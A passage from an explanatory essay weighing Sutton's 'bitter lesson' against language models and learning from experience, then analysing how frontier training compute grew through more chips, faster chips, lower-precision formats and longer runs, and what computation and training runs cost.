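| Learning | Learns from data instead of hand-engineering | 0.69 |
| Search | Uses search and optimization instead of rules of thumb | 0.57 |
| Scalability | Keeps improving with more computation | 0.59 |
| Generality | Uses flexible methods instead of specialized ones | 0.58 |
| Principles | Relies on mathematics instead of copying human or animal intelligence | 0.18 |

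Average scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply from 2015 to 2020, while scores for search stayed roughly flat. The models agreed so little when scoring principles that those scores are close to useless.

Yousefi and Collins also compared the sum of the five scores with citations. For papers from 2010 and 2011, the total explained none of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). It explained 17 percent for 2015, 0.2 percent for 2021 and 9 percent for 2024, though the 2024 papers were only weeks old when their citations were counted. Among 2017 papers, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20 percent more citations. With the other four scores held equal, higher search scores were associated with fewer citations in every year from 2016 to 2021, but the scales overlap so much that this may mean little.

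The field did move in the direction Sutton described, at least in how researchers wrote about their work. But the study can't show that general methods worked better, because citations measure what other researchers took up, and Sutton himself complains that AI is prone to "bandwagons and fashions".

The scoring also has problems. No human expert checked it. The instructions described Sutton's thesis to the models and listed deep learning among the signs of a general method, so a change in vocabulary alone could have raised the scores. The instructions also counted gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a kind of search, which makes the flat line for search hard to interpret.

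### Whether language models confirm the lesson

Language models look like the lesson's greatest success. Nobody writes grammar rules into them, and they improve with more computation. Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up these models, on the grounds that they were the only known way to use huge amounts of computation to learn about the world.

Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said that they use massive computation, but that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and can scale only up to the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

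Part of this dispute is about what counts as human knowledge. Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. She also asks whose knowledge it is. Engineers and chess experts deliberately built knowledge into Deep Blue, whereas the knowledge in a language model's training text comes from millions of people who didn't intend to supply it, and no researcher has to understand it.

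Sutton's own examples give conflicting evidence on whether systems that learn from human data fit the bitter lesson. The vision networks he praised learned from photos that people had labeled, so if they confirm the lesson, language models easily do too. But DeepMind's Go programs improved after the company stopped training them on human games. Judged by that example, language models are still at the stage of the first AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games.

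Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say next, which he thinks is different from learning what will happen. Someone who predicts that a glass will break, and then drops it, finds out whether the prediction was right. A language model, in his view, has no goal in the world to make one answer better than another, and it does not change when something unexpected happens. He therefore thinks imitated text can't serve as a starting point for real knowledge, because a starting point has to be an early guess about some truth, and the setup contains none.

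Patel replied that models do predict the next token, and that training checks this prediction. He added that models notice mistakes and change course while solving a problem, and that further training can give them goals. By then a language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning about the physical world. He did accept that a model could have the goal of finding a proof. This is a considerable concession, because it allows that a system that began by imitating people can acquire a goal wherever its answers can be checked.

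They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, a skill with so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy the one before. Sutton agreed with the account but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error, which people share with animals that never go to school.

### The argument from experience

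In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, the first author of DeepMind's AlphaGo papers, argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. They say this data also lacks the theorems and inventions that people have not yet discovered. They conclude that further progress needs data that gets better as the system does, which a system can produce by acting in the world and observing the results.

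This also requires rewards that come from results. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or people can eat the cake and report whether they liked it. A system that learns to satisfy the expert will never discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", they suggest a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and changes with the user's feedback. Someone still has to choose what to measure, so Brooks's point about relocated human work also applies.

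Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is also the approach Patel recommends, starting with human data and then learning from experience. Few other activities have a checker as reliable as the one for formal proofs. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond simulators with clear rewards to open-ended problems. In April 2025 they predicted that agents that can use computers and other tools would do so. They also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", which fits poorly with the recent acceleration in pretraining that Cotra and Denain describe.

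In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel compared pretraining on human text to fossil fuels, which civilization needed as an intermediate step on the way to renewable energy. Sutton had already answered a version of this argument, telling Patel that starting with human knowledge and adding the scalable method later need not be bad in principle, but in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He guessed that this happens because people become locked into the approach they know. "Always" is too strong, since the version of the Go program that started from human games finished only moderately behind the one that didn't, and AlphaProof started from human proofs and did very well.

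### Sutton and his critics in 2026

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Brooks gave the same figure for the human brain in 2019, when he complained that Sutton's approach used too much power.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Oak Lab's two founders, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. This brings Sutton closer to Welling's position than he was in 2019, since AlphaZero, one of his favorite examples, learned entirely inside a perfect simulator.

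Sutton told Jin Yezi (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the past eight years had somewhat disappointed him because the industry had concentrated on human data, but that the arrival of agents was a turning point. At a conference in Shanghai that week, he presented OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. Hu Hanyan (2026) reported that Sutton conceded nobody can build it yet and said human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

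Some of the debate has moved on to the consequences of the bitter lesson. In *Human-Pilled*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) accepts that "brute force wins out in the end" and asks what will be left for human experts to do and who will pay them for it.

### The version that survives

The strongest version of the bitter lesson is wrong, because people had to invent the methods that made computation useful, and where data are scarce, built-in knowledge can decide whether a system works at all. A narrower version holds up well. When computation grows by orders of magnitude, and data or a reliable way of checking answers grows with it, methods that keep improving with both tend to overtake methods that rely on their designers' knowledge of the problem. This version doesn't specify when that will happen, and it leaves people plenty to do in designing networks, gathering data and choosing goals.

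Language models fit that version but not the stricter one Sutton now defends, which holds that learning from human text is itself a handicap. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence for the stricter version, but it played a game whose rules are fully known. A real test would need a general agent that learns from experience alone, and nobody has built one.

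## How training compute grew: more chips, faster chips, longer runs

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about a billion times as much training compute as AlexNet did in 2012. That is 30 doublings in just under 13 years, or one every 5.1 months. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards, while xAI trained Grok 4 in a data center with about 200,000 GPUs.

### The largest training runs

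In this table, D marks a figure that the developer disclosed and E marks an outside estimate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip type | Chip count | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ (E) | GTX 580 (D) | 2 (D) | 5–6 days (D) |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version (2017) | about 2 × 10²³ (E) | TPUs and GPUs | not disclosed in full | 40 days (D) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ (D) | V100 (D) | about 10,000 (E) | about 15 days (E) |
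| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (E) | A100 (E) | about 25,000 (E) | 90–100 days (E) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (D) | H100 (D) | 16,384 (D) | about 78 days (E) |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ (E) | mostly H100 (D) | about 200,000 in the cluster (D) | not disclosed |
| "Probably Mythos 5" (2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (E, speculative) | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The estimate of AlexNet's training compute is reliable because two methods give similar results. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimates 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, running for 5.5 days at a third of that speed. Counting the network's operations gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Such agreement is fairly typical. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), reports an average gap of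 1.4× between the two methods across 23 pairs of estimates.

For GPT-3, OpenAI published the compute but not the number of chips. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later reported that training took 10,000 V100s 14.8 days, which implies that the chips averaged about 20 percent of their peak speed. For GPT-4, OpenAI has disclosed neither the compute nor the number of chips. Press reports in 2023 described about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of peak speed, and the 2.1 × 10²⁵ in the table is the product of those numbers.

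Any ranking of 2025 models by training compute is based partly on guesses. When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In its tests on models with known compute, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI's lists also differ. One gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a later one gives it 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much.

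The most recent runs are the least well documented. In 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known run. The 1.3 × 10²⁷ figure comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Anthropic has not published a number for Mythos 5. If the largest runs had kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, they would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by November 2026, so either companies have done larger runs without reporting them or growth in the largest runs has slowed. Newer models also don't always use more training compute. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, at a time when, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments.

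### AlphaGo Zero, counted two ways

Published figures for AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of about 350, and much of the argument over growth rates depends on this system.

The program used nearly all its computation to play games rather than to adjust its network. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing one move in self-play took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, because the program ran its network 1,600 times per move, while training on the resulting position took only 10¹¹ FLOP. The 40-day run produced 29 million games of about 150 moves each, which brings the total for self-play to 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

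Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the same program. DeepMind reported that it updated the larger network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 10¹¹ FLOP per position. Epoch AI's figure therefore almost certainly covers only the updates. Erben and colleagues argue that self-play should count too, because the positions were useful only for the network that generated them. That seems right, so the table uses the larger figure.

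AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs when playing matches. Some accounts, including the blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, mistakenly say that DeepMind also trained it on four. Four of Google's first-generation TPUs, each running at its peak of 92 trillion operations a second for 40 days, could have done less than 1 percent of the self-play. DeepMind did publish the hardware for AlphaZero, the program's successor. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, 5,000 TPUs generated AlphaZero's games and 64 trained its network.

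### Why the measured trends disagree

Amodei and Hernandez found in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of 300,000×. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov reported in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. He counted around ten doublings in the largest runs from 2015 to 2018, and less than one from 2018 to 2021.

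| Source | What it measured | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 systems, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018–2021 | over 36 months | under 1.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large systems, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
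| Epoch AI | 428 notable models, 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models, 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

OpenAI's period ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and Lyzhov's starts just after them. By the estimates Lyzhov used, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. AlphaGo Zero therefore made the earlier trend look steeper and the later one look flat. By Epoch AI's current estimate, AlphaGo Zero would not have been a peak for Lyzhov to measure from, because Google's 2016 translation system used ten times as much compute.

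A Go program got so far ahead because games of self-play don't depend on one another. DeepMind could spread them over as many chips as it had, at a time when nobody could usefully train one language model on thousands of chips.

Sevilla and colleagues confirmed OpenAI's result when they analyzed twice as many systems from nearly the same years and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. They offer two explanations for why later growth was slower. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that in late 2015 a few rich companies started a separate series of very large projects, which began at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones and then grew more slowly. A single line fitted through both groups would then be too steep. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation but say they are not confident in it. They picked the very large systems by eye and set the statistical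 cutoff afterward.

Later data make the separate series less necessary. By May 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* had found that training compute grew 4–5× a year in notable models as a whole, in the largest models, in language models and within leading companies. To get that result for the largest models, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because they distorted the trend. Leaving them out is reasonable for describing what usually happens, but it also removes the best evidence that a developer can jump years ahead.

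Training compute for frontier language models is now growing by an estimated 5× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×, so the estimate is not evidence that growth has sped up since the 2010s. Individual models vary widely. Publication date accounts for only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute among the 428 notable models, and researchers still publish important models thousands of times smaller than the largest.

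Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because researchers' training runs grew as their computers improved. OpenAI analyzed systems back to 1959 and found about the same rate, with little sign of the booms and "winters" in AI funding. Sevilla and colleagues date the start of faster growth to about 2010 rather than to AlexNet, which caused no visible jump. They chose the earlier date because researchers were already training networks on GPUs by 2006, and several of those networks had beaten older methods before AlexNet did.

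Forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record so far. In January 2022 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that the growth in training compute could not last long, partly because training was expensive and AI chips were in short supply. GPT-4, released 14 months later, was trained with about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Splitting the growth into its factors

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved, and the training time. AlexNet and Llama 3.1 405B are good models to compare because their developers disclosed the hardware. Llama's training used 8,192 times as many chips as AlexNet's, and each chip's peak speed was about 626 times as high. The training run took 14 times as long, assuming Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours were spread evenly across all the chips, and the share of peak speed achieved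 was about 1.1 times as high.

8,192 × 626 × 14 × 1.1 ≈ 80 million

This matches the ratio of the two compute figures. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for half of the growth, faster chips for just over a third, and the longer run for most of the rest.

Epoch AI did the same for the ten largest models at each point since 2018, fitting a separate trend to each factor:

| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
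|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Share of peak achieved | about 1.1× | 1.0–1.2 |
| All four multiplied | 4.0× | |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

The product falls slightly short because Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model, so each row covers a different set of models. For models with known chip counts, speeds and training times, the product of those three grows 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. The utilization figure is weak because it rests on 22 models and its range includes zero growth.

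Most of the increase since 2018 therefore came from using more chips for longer, which costs more money, and only about a quarter came from better chips. Sutton's argument for the bitter lesson starts from the falling price of computation, but falling prices alone would have produced a much slower trend, closer to the one before 2010.

### Number formats

Part of the gain in chip speed comes from using less precise numbers. On the 32-bit arithmetic AlexNet used, an H100 is only about 42 times as fast as a GTX 580. The remaining factor of 15 comes from special circuits that multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers.

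A computer stores a decimal number much as scientific notation does, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent, which sets the number's magnitude. Using fewer digits saves a lot of hardware, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move between chips faster.

| Format | Sign, exponent and digit bits | H100 peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
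|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 67 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 989 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 989 |
| FP8 (one of two versions) | 1, 4, 3 | 1,979 |

Short number formats can ruin a training run. FP16 has few exponent bits, so it rounds any value below about 0.00000003 to zero, and many of the corrections a network needs are that small. Programmers get around this by multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and dividing it out afterward. Google's BF16 format avoids the problem by keeping all of FP32's exponent bits and storing fewer significant digits.

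The other danger is rounding. Suppose a parameter is 1 and training should raise it by 0.001. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.008, so the result rounds back to 1, and a thousand such updates leave the parameter at 1 instead of doubling it. Training programs therefore usually do the multiplications in 16 bits but keep a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits.

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for training its V3 model in 8 bits. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also support 4-bit formats. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, so one of AlexNet's 32-bit multiplications counts the same as one of DeepSeek's 8-bit ones. If precision mattered much to the result, the compute trend would overstate real growth, but tests like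 DeepSeek's suggest that the overstatement is small.

### Dividing a model among thousands of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Besides the parameters, a typical training program stores a 32-bit master copy of them, the latest corrections and two running averages of past corrections, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter. For the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, that is 6.5 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion, so storing all this would take 81 chips, not counting working space.

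Meta described how it divided the work in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It combined three methods.

Within each server, eight chips split the work of every layer, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip held a slice of the layer's parameters and did its part of the multiplication, and then the chips combined their results. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data several times per layer, so it works well only over the very fast links inside a server.

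Meta also divided the layers into 16 consecutive groups and gave each group to a different set of eight chips. A batch of text passes through the groups like a car on an assembly line, which is why engineers call this pipeline parallelism. The later groups have nothing to do until the first text reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. In the simplest schedule, with p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share of the time is

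(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

If there were 16 groups, the chips would be idle 48 percent of the time with 16 pieces and 19 percent of the time with 64. Engineers reduce idle time further by giving each set of chips several smaller groups of layers, though this requires more communication.

One copy of the model therefore took 8 × 16 = 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies at once, each on different text, for a total of 16,384 chips. After every step, the copies averaged their corrections so that they stayed identical. This is data parallelism, the oldest of the three methods and the easiest to expand.

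But data parallelism has a limit that faster cables can't remove. Running more copies of the model makes the batch of text at each step larger, and beyond some size a larger batch barely improves the correction, just as polling ten million people is hardly more accurate than polling one million. In its analysis, OpenAI attributed the fact that runs between 2014 and 2016 rarely used more than 100 GPUs to this limit. Researchers then learned to train with much larger batches, and Llama 3.1 eventually processed about 16 million tokens per step.

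### Communication and failures

Each of those steps took about six seconds. Each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters, or 6.3 billion bytes of 16-bit corrections, and swapping these with the other copies over Meta's 400-gigabit network would take at least a quarter of a second. The chips could easily do this while they were computing. With ten times as many chips and the same batch, however, the computation would take only 0.6 seconds and the exchange would take as long as before, so it would be much harder to overlap the two. Meta saw a mild version of this problem when it doubled the cluster from 8,192 chips to 16,384 and the share of peak speed they achieved fell from 43 to 41 percent.

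Hardware failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. In one 54-day stretch, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, and Meta traced most of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is only one interruption per chip every 5.8 years, but the chips work in lockstep, so a single failure can stop all of them.

At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and one on 200,000 every 15 minutes. Developers usually save the state of the model regularly and restart from the last copy, which loses the work done since then. When stops come every 15 minutes, saving and restarting have to take seconds, or the cluster will spend much of its time recovering. Meta kept its cluster doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. Larger clusters need better methods to match that, such as spare machines that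 take over while the others keep running.

Sevilla and colleagues suspected in 2022 that such engineering problems were one reason the very largest runs had been growing more slowly than the rest. Clusters have grown since then, which shows that developers could solve many of these problems.

### From two GPUs to Colossus 2

Training on more than eight GPUs was unusual before 2014. By 2016 Google was using 800 to search for better network designs. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares this with the 16,384 H100 GPUs used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. The comparison understates the growth in computing power, because an H100 is far faster than a 2016 GPU. It also leaves out Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on a larger but undisclosed number of TPUs.

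To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents. Earlier in 2026, the largest AI data center it knew of was one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000. By November, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

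If all of Colossus 2 could work on one run at 35 percent of its peak, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about 11 hours and Grok 4's in 11 days. A 100-day run would use roughly 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the amount training compute would have reached by November 2026 if it had grown 5× a year from Grok 4. So the hardware exists for a run that keeps up with that trend, whether or not anyone has done one.

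Few companies would use a whole site that way, since they also need chips for experiments and for answering users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's known training runs did not grow 17-fold in those two years. A run can also use more than one site, although slow links between distant sites make the communication problem worse. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

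### Why runs beyond about nine months do not pay

The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue for long, because a developer that starts a run commits to the chips and methods available at the time. A shorter run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may overtake the longer one.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has a fixed budget for chips. A run of t years has to start t years before that date. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing speed, so chips and methods together improve 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times a year. The value of the run is then proportional to

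t × 4.05⁻ᵗ

The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. Their product is highest when t = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

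A six-month run is nearly as good as a nine-month one, and it frees the developer's chips sooner. The best length depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would drop to 5.7 months. Epoch AI's range for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The model also assumes that a developer can't change its methods partway through a run. To the extent that it can, longer runs make more sense.

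If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then lose one of its three main sources of growth. Longer runs have contributed 1.53× a year since 2018. Without them, compute would have grown 2.7× a year instead of 4.17×, doubling every 8.3 months instead of every 5.8.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows about 2.4× a year, almost the same rate as the world's stock of Nvidia computing power, which grows 2.3×. Training clusters could grow much faster than that only by taking an ever larger share of the world's AI chips.

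## The price of computation and the cost of a training run

Training AlexNet in 2012 used about $11 worth of hardware and electricity, at 2025 prices. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs well over half a billion dollars. Computation became much cheaper between the two runs, but most of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more.

### The cost of one operation

Price-performance is the peak speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. The cost of an operation that a chip actually performs also depends on how long its owner keeps it, how busy it is and how much electricity it draws:

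cost per FLOP = (purchase price ÷ hours of use + electricity cost per hour) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

The table shows this calculation for the GTX 580, AlexNet's graphics card, and the GB300, the AI chip on which buyers spent the most at the end of 2025. Nvidia launched the GTX 580 in late 2010 at $499, about $740 in 2025 money. The GB300's price is calculated from data published by Epoch AI. The assumptions are that each chip runs around the clock for four years at a third of its peak speed, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, cooling included.

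| | GTX 580 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price (2025 dollars) | $740 | about $42,000 |
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 1.58 × 10¹² (32-bit) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) |
| Power draw | 244 watts | 1,400 watts |
| Purchase cost per hour of use | 2.1 cents | $1.20 |
| Electricity per hour | 2.4 cents | 14 cents |
| FLOP per dollar | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

A dollar buys about 54 times as many operations on the newer chip. The two went on sale about 14 and a half years apart, so the cost of an operation halved roughly every two and a half years.

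Electricity per operation fell by a factor of about 280, but the purchase cost per operation fell by a factor of only 28, so electricity's share of the hourly cost dropped from more than half for the gaming card to about a tenth for the GB300. An idle GB300 therefore costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, and scrapping it after two years instead of four would almost double the cost of each operation.

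A chip also needs a server and a network. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the server multiplies the price of the bare chip by 1.64 and that networking adds another 23 percent, which brings the total to about twice the bare chip's price. For an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, the full cost is about $1.57 an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the H800, a similar chip, rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the H100's cost is at the low end of that range. The rest of the rent has to cover the building, the staff, idle hours and the owner's profit.

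### How fast price-performance improves

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI compared 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across all of them, and every 2.1 years among the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, found a doubling every 2.6 years.

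Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is higher, at 49 percent a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent range is 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's new method divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, so a chip counts in proportion to its sales. The series covers 24 chips and ends in December 2025.

Price-performance improved in jumps. It rose only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were getting H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300 and accounted for 79 percent of spending by the end of 2025. Because the trend is fitted to twelve quarters that include only one change of generation, it could look quite different after the next one.

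Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. For the chips Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay their manufacturers, which does not include a margin like Nvidia's. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though an outside customer could not have bought one at that price. Epoch AI lowers the price of the H100 over time but keeps every other chip's price fixed, so the series does not reflect later discounts or shortages for those chips.

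### What number formats do to the trend

The long-run series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips using only their 32-bit speed and purchase price. By that measure, an H100 gives only about 20 percent more speed per dollar than AlexNet's card did. The gain is 18-fold if the H100's 16-bit speed is used instead. The 32-bit gain is small because Nvidia charges much more for data-center chips than for gaming cards, and because most of an H100's extra speed is in circuits that a 32-bit measure leaves out. The older studies found steady 32-bit progress largely because they included so many gaming cards.

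Epoch AI's newer measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats. But the GB300 does six times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. Epoch AI's comparison of the GB300 with older chips matches only if it used the 4-bit speed, though developers still train mostly in 8 and 16 bits. From the first quarter of the series to the last, price-performance grew about 40 percent a year (the fitted line is steeper because growth was slow at both ends). Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers that to about 31 percent, close to the older estimates.

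Epoch AI also calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. That is again an improvement of about 49 percent a year over nine years. The difference between the old rate and the new one is therefore probably due more to how they were calculated than to faster progress in chips.

### Three prices for GPT-4

A developer that buys a cluster still has it after the training run, so it makes little sense to charge the whole purchase to one model. Cottier and colleagues instead use amortization, which charges each run only for the value its hardware loses during the run. They assume hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year, because newer chips offer more for the money.

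The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to acquire. Chips of that type had been available for about two years when training began, so this estimate values the cluster at roughly half its purchase price. Over about 95 days of training, the cluster lost 8 percent of that value, or $35 million, and electricity brings the total to around $40 million. Renting 25,000 chips for the same period at $1.50 an hour would have cost about $86 million. The $800 million, $40 million and $86 million figures are all defensible estimates of what GPT-4 cost to train, although the highest is 20 times the lowest.

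On average, chips account for 44 percent of the amortized cost of a frontier training run, other server components for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. These figures exclude staff pay. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project, with experiments, failed attempts and staff pay. Pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total. The hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, and the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284.

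The amortized cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost is largely guesswork, raises the rate to about 3×. If growth continued at 2.4× a year, the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5× a year.

### Final runs and the rest of the research bill

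Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

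The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public, so those totals are reliable. The estimates for final runs are much less certain. The final-run share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a factor of ten. These are also shares of dollars spent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments keep chips less busy.

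If a company spends most of its money finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can save most of that money. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle whether it is right.

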